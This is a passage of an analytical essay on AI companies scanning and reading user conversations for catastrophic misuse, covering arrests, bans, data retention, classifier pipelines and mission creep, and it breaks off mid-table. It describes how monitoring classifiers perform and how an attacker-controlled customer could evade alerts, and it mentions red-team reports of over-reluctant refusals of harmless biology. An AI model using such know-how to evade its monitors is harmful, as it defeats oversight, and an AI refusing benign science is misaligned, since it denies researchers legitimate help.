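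Whether a Florida woman committed a crime by writing a threat to Claude may depend on the fact that Anthropic reads conversations. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), the statute applies only if someone makes the threat in a way that lets another person view it. A threat in a paper diary locked in a drawer would presumably not qualify. A prosecutor could argue that her messages do qualify, because Anthropic's terms allow its staff to read them. Her lawyer could reply that she was writing to a machine and never meant anyone to see the words.

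If courts accept the prosecutor's argument, private writing would become a crime partly because a human reviewer could see it. A conviction would also give users good reason to keep violent thoughts to themselves, including people who write about them to calm down.

We don't know whether she would have attacked anyone. If she would have, the arrest may have saved lives and counts as a benefit of reading conversations, but if she was venting, she is one of the people the practice harmed. Reviewers have to decide before anyone can know, and it often remains unclear afterward whether they were right, because someone who never attacks may have been harmless or may have been stopped.

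*Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026) counts the woman's conversation as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. That is a tiny number compared with the number of users, but other forms of monitoring show how far the police may go once software has flagged a sentence that looks like a threat.

On 30 October 2026, police in Daytona Beach arrested a 15-year-old girl who had allegedly typed "how to kill the president" and "im just kidding" on a school-issued laptop, according to *Florida teen arrested for typing 'how to kill the president'* (Frigerio, 2026). WFTV's *Mainland High student arrested for typing threat against Donald Trump* (2026) reports that a monitoring program had flagged the text. Neither report establishes that she was writing to a chatbot. The case matters because she was arrested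 even though the software evidently worked as intended and an adult could have read both phrases.

An arrest can do lasting damage even if the case fails. FOX 35 Orlando's *Charges dismissed against man accused of making social media threats* describes a Florida man arrested over posts on X threatening the state's governor and other officials. He faced five counts, including two of making written threats, before the charges were dismissed. His posts were public, so private messages to a chatbot would probably be no easier to prosecute.

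After OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police, Al-Sibai asked in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* how the company would stop someone from impersonating an enemy and typing violent threats so that the police would raid the enemy's home. Better scanning software wouldn't prevent this, because the threats would actually appear in the conversation and only the name on the account would be false.

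Others worried that armed officers would arrive during a mental health crisis and make it worse. Earlier that year, police had killed a man whose delusions centred on a chatbot. A public defender pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes and depend on confidentiality. People in these groups are more likely than most to be flagged, and some of them would be among those harmed most by it.

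### Lost accounts

Losing an account is much more common than arrest. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed.

These figures cover bans of every kind, including those for fraud, spam and using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. They don't show how many bans were for suspected weapons work, or how many involved an employee reading a conversation. They also don't show how many people broke a rule by mistake, for example because they hadn't understood it.

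Anthropic's appeal figures give a rough idea of how often enforcement goes wrong. If Anthropic was right to reverse 42,000 bans on appeal, it wrongly closed at least that many accounts in six months. If the other 11 million bans had been mistaken at the same rate as those appealed, the total would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably much lower, because a spammer is less likely to appeal than someone who has done nothing wrong. But some innocent people don't appeal either, and reviewers may wrongly reject some appeals.

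A ban may matter little to someone who can switch to another chatbot. It matters more if the account holds years of notes, or if an employee needs it for her job. A scientist banned on suspicion of making a weapon might also worry about what the company has recorded and whether it has told anyone else.

### Stored conversations as a hazard

People can suffer later because a company kept their conversations, even if no employee reads them. In May 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times was suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to look for evidence. The order included conversations that users had deleted, temporarily overriding their decision even though they had nothing to do with the dispute.

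OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The newspaper had also asked for 1.4 billion conversations and later cut its demand to 20 million, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). OpenAI said it was removing names, passwords and other identifying details, and that only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their consultants would see the text. It still objected that almost none of the conversations were relevant to the case. The newspaper pointed out that another AI company had agreed to hand over five million chats in a different lawsuit. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to produce the 20 million.

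OpenAI was a party to the lawsuit and had its own reasons to resist, so its description of the demand as an invasion of privacy deserves some scepticism. Removing names greatly reduces the danger to any one user. But conversations are harder to anonymise than bank statements, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in their own words.

Ordinary lawsuits can be more intrusive because the lawyers already know whose conversations they want. In a divorce or a dispute with an employer, one side can ask a court to make the other hand over relevant chats. Neither such a request nor a police warrant can obtain text that no longer exists.

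Conversations can also leak. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet. Employees and contractors are a further risk. TechSpot noted reports that contractors working on Microsoft Copilot's image editor can see users' prompts and uploaded photographs, some of them sexual. The contractors judge whether the edits are accurate, which has nothing to do with preventing harm.

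The search for catastrophic misuse adds to these dangers only through the extra storage it leads to. Chatbot companies store most conversations anyway so that users can return to them, and the New York Times would have sued OpenAI whether or not OpenAI scanned for pathogens. Anthropic can keep a deleted consumer conversation for up to two years if it was flagged, instead of 30 days. For business customers that previously had zero data retention, the search accounts for all 30 days of storage. A company could reduce the added danger by deleting text as soon as a reviewer dismisses a flag, or by using systems that hide flagged text from its own staff.

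### How evenly the losses fall

Reading conversations can harm everyone a little, through the chilling effect and the small added risk of a leak. It can also lead to arrests and wrongful bans, which seriously harm a few people and leave most unaffected. Supporters of reading sometimes describe the harm as spread thinly across everyone, but that is true only of the chilling effect and the risk of a leak.

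Earlier examples assumed that reading cost the average user ten cents a year. The table shows one way to reach that figure for a billion users. All the numbers are illustrative, and the people in the last three rows are innocent.

| Who bears the loss | Number of people | Loss to each | Total | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone whose conversations the software scans | 1 billion | 5 cents | $50 million | 5 cents |
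| People whose conversations an employee reads | 1 million | $30 | $30 million | 3 cents |
| People who lose their accounts | 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 million | 1 cent |
| People referred to the police | 100 | $100,000 | $10 million | 1 cent |

Half of the total loss falls on about one user in 1,000, and a tenth falls on 100 people. If reading conversations removed 1% of the added risk of an epidemic, it would be worth about $1 a year to each user, ten times the average loss. The benefits would easily exceed the losses, and would still exceed them if the company referred ten times as many innocent people.

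The widely shared losses affect whether the policy passes a cost-benefit test more than the losses to people wrongly banned or referred. If the chilling effect cost each user $1 a year instead of five cents, the policy would fail even if the company never wrongly banned or referred anyone. Nobody has measured this effect among chatbot users, so the estimate that most influences the result is also the least reliable. Counting only the people who complain, appeal or go to court would leave the effect out.

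Averaging losses in money can also understate the harm when they fall on a few people. Losing $100,000 would ruin many people, while 100,000 people who each lost $1 would barely notice. An economist can correct for this by giving more weight to large losses, or by asking what each person would accept to bear the risk. But even a corrected average doesn't show who is likely to bear the losses. Virologists, crime novelists, defence lawyers and people in mental distress are more likely to be flagged than people who want recipes, and they will probably be flagged again the following year, so they can't expect the benefits and losses to even out over time, as most users can.

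Compensation would help, and it would probably be cheap. Paying $100,000 to each of the 100 innocent people in the last row would cost one cent per user, so a company that believed reading was worth $1 per user could afford it. Money wouldn't fully make up for an arrest, though. The company would also need a fair way to decide who was innocent, and it would have to tell people that it had referred them.

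## Whether reading can be confined to pathogen enhancement and similar dangers

Virologists, novelists and others whom software is likely to flag by mistake would have less to fear if companies looked only for pathogen enhancement and a few comparable dangers. But the narrower search would cover just as many people, because software must examine every conversation, including those about recipes and divorces, to find the ones that concern a pathogen.

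How much it matters that software scans conversations depends partly on whether scanning alone takes away any privacy, which philosophers dispute. Companies can still limit what the software flags, who reads the flagged text, and what anyone may do with it.

### How software narrows the search

In 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage automated check on every conversation, covering users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. A small, fast classifier first decides whether the text is about biology. If it isn't, the check ends there. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides which category of biological threat it belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it.

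The categories depend on how likely a request is to have an honest purpose. "Dual use" means the same knowledge can serve good and harmful ends.

| Category | What it covers | How OpenAI trained the agent to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Help that is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers make | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use | Help that makes a real difference to designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating agent | Give no detailed, practical help |
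| Low-risk dual use | General scientific explanations that would not enable anyone to do laboratory work | Answer |

OpenAI set the classifier to miss as little biology as possible. In a test on text resembling real traffic, it caught 96% of the biological content, and 74% of what it passed on was about biology. OpenAI gave the reasoning model a harder test, which included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had worked on an earlier version. The model caught 84% of the text it should have flagged, and 65% of its flags were correct. OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous text.

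The share of correct flags would probably be much lower in live use than in the test, because dangerous text is rarer. If 1,000 of a million biology conversations contained something the reasoning model should flag, it would flag 838 of them at the rate in the test. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, that would add 9,990 mistakes, and only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

Even a correct flag doesn't mean that the user is dangerous. OpenAI's high-risk category explicitly includes work on vaccines and medicines, so flagging a vaccine researcher who asks how to grow a virus counts as a success in the test, although she is a false positive for the purposes of human review. A classifier that made no mistakes could still produce a list made up mostly of honest scientists.

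OpenAI uses the same categories to choose accounts for human review, which involves specialists in biological threats. It tested this process on its red teamers, people it had asked to attack the system. Every red teamer who was active over two days was queued for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. The process can evidently find people who make a sustained effort to get dangerous answers, but the test doesn't show how often it would also flag a biologist doing ordinary work.

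A company could reduce this problem by using the broad category for blocking and a narrow one for reading. Software would withhold detailed help with growing a virus without identifying the user to any employee. It would send a conversation to a reviewer only if the user asked for something with almost no honest purpose, such as a way to hide an order from a DNA supplier. OpenAI's plan to give vetted scientists fuller access relies on the same distinction, since they would get detailed answers to dual-use questions but the software would still block weaponisation.

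The drawback is that a reviewer would never see the conversations of an attacker who asked only dual-use questions. The company could make an exception and read the conversations of users who persist after many refusals. OpenAI expects an attacker would need to keep probing its model for weeks or months, which few honest users would have reason to do once they knew vetted access existed.

### Where pathogen enhancement begins

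A narrow flag also needs a definition. The US government's 2024 policy on dangerous biological research covers experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape existing immunity, if the result could seriously threaten public health or national security. A virus found in nature doesn't count as enhanced, however dangerous it is.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace this policy. The order's own definition is broader. It lists seven outcomes, including changing which species a pathogen can infect and helping it evade diagnostic tests, and covers toxins, which can't spread from person to person.

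Whether the chikungunya request that Anthropic blocked counts as pathogen enhancement depends on how the term is defined. Officials might disagree about whether a mosquito-borne virus that seldom kills could cause the kind of pandemic that the 2024 policy addresses. Making the virus more harmful would fit the executive order's definition more easily, provided the consequences for society could be significant. OpenAI's high-risk category is broader than either definition because it includes growing or stabilising a virus without enhancing it. A company that used this category but told users it was looking for "pathogen enhancement" would be flagging much of practical virology.

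Vaccine research often uses the same methods as pathogen enhancement. Flu vaccine manufacturers need strains that grow quickly in eggs or cells, so scientists alter the virus to make it grow better. To find out whether a vaccine will keep working, scientists may expose a virus to antibodies and see which mutations let it escape them.

Research that supports disease surveillance can look even more alarming. In experiments published in 2012, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu viruses until they spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in the wild, while critics feared the results would help someone start a pandemic. Both could be right, because a list of dangerous mutations is useful for either purpose.

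American officials have dealt with this partly by considering the purpose of the work. A 2017 federal framework exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development and production, including the creation of fast-growing strains. Officials can apply such exemptions because they know who the scientist is, what she plans to do and where. Scanning software has only the text, and an attacker can describe his project as vaccine research. OpenAI acknowledges that its boundaries may conflict with expert assessments, since experts disagree about dual-use work, and says its policy errs toward restricting too much.

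There is little evidence about how often biologists suffer as a result. During OpenAI's tests, red teamers with relevant doctorates submitted 179 reports, 25 of which described the agent being too reluctant to discuss harmless biology. The red teamers were looking for failures, so their reports don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Those 25 reports also concern refusals, which harm a scientist much less than a ban or a call to the police. A company could measure the more serious mistakes by asking biologists to do their normal work on accounts that its reviewers couldn't tell from anyone else's, and counting how many of those accounts the reviewers read or banned.

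### Who reads flagged conversations

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether their own employees need to read what software flags. The dispute concerned business customers and began in June with Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, which ended zero data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic said that repeated jailbreak attempts, espionage by governments and data extortion are dangers that become visible only across many requests.

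*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5, the first widely available model under the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported that in August Anthropic predicted the rule would be unpopular and might lose it business, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

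*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 19 August 2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations. The text stays either in storage that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the risk's category and severity and can decide whether to act, but its staff can't open the text. The customer receives the full alert and may show OpenAI the conversation, for example to appeal against a decision.

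OpenAI makes one exception because it must report child sexual abuse material. It keeps images that software flags as possible examples and has staff check them, so even this scheme doesn't confine human review to catastrophic misuse.

The Wall Street Journal saw OpenAI's preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's dissatisfied customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A day after OpenAI's post, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its own rule. Anthropic announced the details on 1 September, alongside a new model. Axios covered the announcement in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

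Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a customer store its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches them for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details. The customer's staff review whatever the software flags, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, many of which had rules about who may see confidential legal or medical information.

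By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option and referred to a technical white paper on the system. It also described two other arrangements, Private Retention and Safety Retention. Anthropic's system was further behind. *Covered Models* still described it as due to be introduced in phases from the autumn. The default remained 30 days of storage, including for Claude Fable 5.2, which joined the list of covered models on 9 November. Eligible businesses could temporarily use the covered models with zero data retention for internal applications.

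| Arrangement for business customers | Where the text is stored | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | A small group of reviewers whom Anthropic has approved |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | On storage the customer controls | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees only the category and severity |
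| OpenAI's Private Retention | On OpenAI's servers, encrypted | No OpenAI reviewer, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |

Safety Retention weakens OpenAI's promise that its staff will not read the text. OpenAI can impose it on a particular customer if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and must tell the customer in writing beforehand. But reviewers may then read anything the software flags as a possible breach of OpenAI's usage policies or the customer's contract. So a suspicion about a biological weapon could lead an employee to read a conversation about something much less serious. OpenAI could avoid this by letting reviewers read only text related to the severe risk that prompted the change.

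Customers also have to trust the software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a program has to decrypt text to scan it, wherever the text is stored, so a promise that employees can't see the text is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

Remote attestation, which lets a customer check which program a distant computer is running, may be part of the answer. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that techniques like this can give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists appeals and software updates among the remaining challenges. An update could widen the search without customers noticing, so they would need to know what had changed as well as that the program was genuine.

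Letting the customer review its own flags has advantages in biology. A vaccine company knows what its scientists are working on and can ask them about it, so it is less likely than OpenAI to mistake routine research for a plot. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must now find people to handle the alerts. A bank's security team may recognise stolen passwords well but know nothing about biological viruses.

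The arrangement fails if the customer is the attacker. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, obtained chemicals through companies it controlled. If such a company used Enterprise Frontier Safeguards today, the alerts would go to the people planning the attack. Under OpenAI's system, OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity of the risk and could close the account. Anthropic's announcement mentions no equivalent signal, although software would still block some dangerous requests as they arrived. A sensible compromise would be to send the text to the customer and, for the few most serious categories, a brief warning to the AI company.

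Pathogens were not the main reason for the dispute. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Anthropic's examples also mostly concern hacking. Some cyberattacks could be as serious as an epidemic, and de Mello Barreto singles out attacks on critical infrastructure and engineered pathogens as the two forms of misuse that deserve particular attention. But data extortion and password theft are usually less serious, and the number of people an epidemic could kill doesn't justify storing conversations to prevent these crimes. A company needs a separate argument for that, and may have a good one, because businesses want protection from thieves who use their accounts.

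The storage period may also be better suited to catching hackers than bioterrorists. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic says it needs to keep data for a meaningful time but doesn't argue that this has to be 30 days. If an attacker needs months to make a pathogen, as OpenAI's analysis suggests he might, a company that keeps conversations for only 30 days could miss the connection between his early questions and his later ones. Keeping everyone's text for a year would let the company catch more of these connections but would intrude much more on privacy. A company could instead delete the conversation and keep only a brief record that the account had asked about a dangerous subject.

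These protections don't extend to the public. Axios reported that OpenAI's system is for eligible business customers and developers, and that people with free or paid consumer ChatGPT plans keep their existing settings. Anthropic also designed its system for businesses. A woman who asks a chatbot about her illness therefore can't prevent an AI company's employees from reading her flagged conversation, as a bank can, even though hers may be more intimate. Human review by the company also continues on consumer accounts, which a lone attacker without an employer is most likely to use.

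A practical reason for the difference is that a consumer has no security department to receive an alert, and sending it to the user would warn an attacker. But companies could adopt part of the design for consumers. A reviewer might start with the category, the severity and a short excerpt, and open the rest of the conversation only if the excerpt suggested a serious danger. Reviewers would still have to read further before they banned anyone or called the police.

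### What reviewers may do with what they find

Reviewers who open a conversation to look for a weapon may find evidence of something else. De Mello Barreto proposes limits on this for a possible law that would require AI companies to monitor for catastrophic misuse:

- Software would scan only for indicators of catastrophic risk that had been set in advance.
- Companies could not send the government conversations in bulk that nobody had flagged.
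- Companies would delete the data after a fixed period, unless a warrant preserved it.
- The police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they discovered other harms.
- Independent boards would check whether the monitoring was expanding, and users could sue if anyone improperly accessed or shared their data.

De Mello Barreto accepts that such extensive safeguards may prove unnecessary. A company that scans voluntarily could adopt most of them today. But it can't control what the police do with a conversation it refers to them, and it can drop a voluntary limit at any time.

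The ban on other uses is the hardest to accept in full. If a reviewer opened a virologist's flagged conversation and discovered that she was evading tax, the ban would stop anyone from using this against her. That seems reasonable, because no company could have justified reading her conversation to look for tax evasion. But if she were planning to poison her husband, the ban, taken literally, would also stop the police from using the conversation to save him, since one murder isn't a catastrophe, and hardly anyone would want that.

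American police follow a more permissive rule. When officers are searching lawfully and see obvious evidence of another crime in plain view, they may seize it, but they may not search further on suspicion alone. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), officers entered a flat because someone had fired a bullet through its floor. They noticed expensive stereo equipment and moved some of it to read the serial numbers. The Supreme Court held that moving the equipment was a separate search that required probable cause.

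This rule would protect a chatbot user much less than it protected Hicks. An officer looking for a gunman has no reason to turn over a stereo, but a reviewer trying to understand a flag has good reason to read the whole conversation, which puts everything in it in plain view.

The US rules on addiction treatment are a better model. Congress worried that people would avoid treatment if their records could be used to prosecute them, so since the 1970s federal law has restricted the use of records from federally assisted programmes. Unless the patient consents or a court allows it, prosecutors can't use the records as evidence against her, and the police can't use them to investigate her or apply for a warrant. These restrictions also bind officials outside the clinic who receive the records.

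A court can let investigators use the records against a patient only for an extremely serious crime, such as homicide, rape or armed robbery. The judge must also find that the records are likely to be of substantial value, that investigators have no other effective way to get the information, and that the public interest outweighs the harm to the patient and to the programme's ability to treat people. Staff may still report suspected child abuse, and crimes that patients commit on the premises.

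A similar law could let companies search for pathogen enhancement without making their reviewers informants about every other crime. Prosecutors could not use what a reviewer found about the virologist's tax evasion. Her plan to poison her husband would qualify as extremely serious. The law could let the company warn the police immediately when someone's life was in danger, and a judge would decide later whether prosecutors could use the text. Users would also have less reason to avoid writing about drugs or debts, because a reviewer's accidental discovery of them could not lead to a prosecution.

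The comparison with addiction clinics is limited because clinics can't do their job unless patients speak honestly about something illegal, whereas most uses of a chatbot don't depend on admitting to a crime. The law would also have to cover the company's own decisions, because the company can close a user's account without involving the police.

Without such a law, a company could tell its reviewers to report what they find only if looking for it would have justified opening the conversation. A planned murder would pass this test, but tax evasion wouldn't. The company would still have to report child abuse images, even if they failed the test. Deleting the conversation promptly after dismissing a flag also matters here, because a prosecutor with a warrant could otherwise use what the reviewer had ignored.

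This policy would sometimes protect people who don't deserve it. A reviewer might learn that a user was stealing from her elderly father and have to say nothing while he lost his savings. Silence would not restore the user's privacy, so the argument for it depends on its effect on later searches. If searches for pathogens regularly produced convictions for theft, the police and prosecutors would have a reason to want more of these searches even if the danger of an epidemic had passed.

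## Whether powers granted for catastrophes spread to lesser harms

The fear that police and prosecutors would want more searches even after the danger of an epidemic had passed is a slippery-slope argument. The concern is mission creep, the use of a power beyond the purpose that justified it. Slippery-slope arguments have a poor reputation because anyone can claim that a modest policy will lead to a terrible one, so it is important to distinguish good ones from bad ones.

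### When a slippery-slope argument is sound

In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer distinguished the case at hand, which may be harmless, from the "danger case" that people fear. A slippery-slope argument depends on the prediction that allowing the first will make the second more likely. The Incidental Economist illustrates this with income tax. A government could in theory tax incomes at 100%, but it has no incentive to wreck the economy, so nobody treats income tax as a slippery slope. Schauer thought many slippery-slope claims were exaggerated, but he did not reject them all.

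In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) explains how such a prediction could come true. He defines a slippery slope as any situation where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that *others* will later make a decision you oppose. A clear line between the two decisions therefore doesn't rule out a slippery slope. Anyone can tell a scan for pathogen enhancement from a scan for shoplifting, but the people who run the system in five years may not care about the difference. Anyone who argues that they will ignore it has to name the mechanism that would lead them to do so.

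The risk of spread also needs a rough estimate. Suppose a narrow scan is worth $1 a year to each user and costs ten cents in lost privacy, while general reading of conversations would leave each user $5 a year worse off. If the narrow scan raises the chance of general reading by ten percentage points, that adds 50 cents to its expected cost, and the scan is still worth having. It stops being worth having if the increase exceeds 18 points.

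LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, doubts that people need slippery slope arguments, because even when one is cogent, another argument usually makes the same point better. An opponent of scanning could object instead that the company has set no limits on what its software looks for, which is often the clearer complaint. But whether a limit will last depends on what other people do later, so some prediction is unavoidable. Forgoing a scan could also lead to more surveillance, as Bostrom warns that an epidemic would bring far harsher surveillance than a scan that might have prevented it.

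### How a scan for pathogens could widen

Volokh's main example is the claim that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. He lists six ways this could happen and finds only two fairly plausible. In both, a register makes confiscation easier. Police can use it to identify which houses to search, and it may also give them legal grounds for the searches.

An AI company that scans conversations for pathogen threats has already paid for software, storage and reviewers. Suppose the system costs $50 million a year, and adding a category such as fraud costs another $1 million. If finding fraud is worth $5 million a year to the company, it wouldn't build the system for that alone, but it has a good reason to add fraud once the system exists. The user's loss of privacy is no smaller, because a reviewer who opens a conversation about a false insurance claim intrudes as much as if the company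 had built the system to find fraud.

A shortage of reviewers has so far limited the spread of these powers to lesser harms. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. A company with too few reviewers has to save them for the worst cases. This limit will weaken if AI models take over more of the reviewing.

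The legal mechanism applies too, because an ordinary warrant already reaches any flagged conversation the company has kept, even in an unrelated case.

Powers can also spread by changing what people think is normal or fair. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, many people assume that if a rule exists, the reasons for it are probably sound, and then accept other proposals based on the same reasons. A user who is used to a scan for weapons may find a scan for drugs normal. This could also weaken legal protection in the United States, where courts ask whether a person's expectation of privacy is reasonable.

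Demands for equal treatment are probably more powerful in this case. If a company reports a man who wants to make a virus, the parents of a murdered child will ask why it didn't report the man who wrote about shooting children, and the company will find it hard to tell them that eight deaths are too few. Volokh also describes slippery slopes that begin when people evade the first rule and its supporters then want stronger enforcement. If banned users return under other names, for example, the company will come under pressure to check everyone's identity.

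A first step can also strengthen the people who want the next one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives the example of letting immigrants vote, which may lead to more benefits for them. Scanning conversations could similarly create a constituency of reviewers, software suppliers and police units that depend on referrals. There is little sign yet that such a group has influenced AI companies, which make few referrals.

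Narrow rules can also be hard to apply. Deciding whether a request concerns pathogen enhancement takes a biologist, while a rule against "dangerous content" is easier to apply, so a company might gradually adopt the broader rule. But a restriction that is hard to apply can also be dropped. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* recounts, the US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech protection, partly because the test was so hard to administer.

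Volokh thinks slopes are unlikely when voters are fully rational, have unlimited time, and always prefer options closer to their favourite. The last condition can fail even among sensible people. Imagine a company whose directors fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | No scan | Scan for all crimes | Scan for pathogens only |
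| Moderate | Scan for pathogens only | No scan | Scan for all crimes |
| Security first | Scan for all crimes | Scan for pathogens only | No scan |

The first group likes the pathogen scan least because it upsets users and catches hardly anyone. The other two groups prefer it to no scan, so it wins the first vote by two groups to one. If the board later votes on widening the scan to all crimes, the wider scan also wins by two to one, even though two of the three groups would rather have no scan than the wider one. The moderates get what they want in the first vote but end up with their last choice. They could have avoided this by voting against the pathogen scan.

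### Powers that spread

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing system for Covid-19, in March 2020, and ministers promised to use its data only for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly 80% of residents had joined. A minister then told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police had already sought it in a murder case.

Singapore's criminal procedure code already let the police demand almost any data, so the system was extended to crime without anyone deciding that it should be. The minister who had made the promise said he had not thought of the code at the time. After public anger, parliament passed a law in February 2021 limiting police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape. This limit was looser than the original promise. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison.

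Delayed-notice warrants in the United States spread differently. They let the police search a home in secret and tell the owner later. Some courts had allowed such searches before Congress authorized them in the Patriot Act, after the attacks of September 2001. The Justice Department counted 47 such warrants in the Act's first year and a half. Later figures come from the federal courts' reports to Congress and include requests to extend the delay.

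| Year to September | Requests | For drug cases | For terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 | 37 |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 | 51 |

Requests for these warrants nearly tripled in three years, and by 2013 fewer than one in 200 concerned terrorism. But the Patriot Act never limited the warrants to terrorism. Congress granted a general power during an emergency involving one kind of crime, and the police used it as the text allowed. For AI too, the wording of a power should be compared with the argument for it. Anthropic's terms already go far beyond epidemics, since they allow disclosure to prevent serious harm to property.

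The British councils that watched people over minor matters, as Poole did over a school place, are a partly misleading example of powers spreading from catastrophes to lesser harms. Councils had carried out covert surveillance before the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 gave them a procedure for authorising it, though newspapers called these anti-terrorism powers. The Act made the practice look official but left the decision to each council's own managers. The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 operations by 372 councils in the two years to March 2010. Parliament responded with a law that, from November 2012, required a magistrate's approval and limited most covert surveillance to offences carrying at least six months in prison.

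Bank reporting has grown the most. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. That threshold stayed the same for more than 50 years despite inflation, so a rule aimed at transactions worth about $75,000 in today's money came to cover ordinary ones such as the sale of a used car. Banks filed 20.8 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023. They and other financial firms also filed 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity, up from about 62,000 in 1996, when the current system began.

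Some of this growth reflects more customers and more types of business under the rules, but much of it probably comes from one-sided penalties. A bank that misses a money launderer can face a large fine (TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024), while the law protects a bank that reports an innocent customer in good faith. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, banks that kept track said the authorities followed up on a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports. Investigators also search the reports without contacting the bank, so 4% understates their use. Even so, a law that punished AI companies only for failing to report users would give them the same reason to report too many.

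### Limits that held

Australia's national contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, had a better record than Singapore's. A federal law of May 2020 made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the data for anything but contact tracing. The law also overrode any other law that would have allowed such use, which closed the gap the Singaporean minister had missed. No police force is known to have used the data. Western Australia had a separate check-in app without this protection, and its police obtained the records in two investigations, one of them into a murder. The state then banned police from obtaining such records.

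The comparison is unusually good because the country, disease and period were the same. It is still imperfect, because COVIDSafe kept most contact records on people's phones until they tested positive, which left less data for police to seek.

A clear legal ban can still fail. In late 2021, police in Mainz, Germany, were looking for witnesses to a fatal fall outside a restaurant. With the local health office's help, they obtained the details of 21 guests from a check-in app called Luca, although federal law prohibited this. Police could not have obtained such a list from Germany's official warning app, because it never collected one.

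Limits on sharing US census answers failed in an emergency but later recovered. During the Second World War, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census answers, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living in Washington. Confidentiality returned after the war. In 1980, FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize forms. A census worker held them off until her superiors settled the matter with the FBI, and the agents got no confidential information. A strict statute supported her, with criminal penalties for staff who disclose answers, and her employer depended on public trust.

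These successes are less famous than the failures because a police force that never asks for a database makes no news. The cases of creep described here are therefore a biased sample, and they can show how a power spreads but not how often. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to list every surveillance power granted over some period, including the forgotten ones, and follow each one.

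### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

OpenAI's published rules on calling the police seem, at first, to show a power spreading from epidemics to lesser harms.

| Date | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | It may notify the police of "egregious" biological misuse |
| August 2025 | It may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others |
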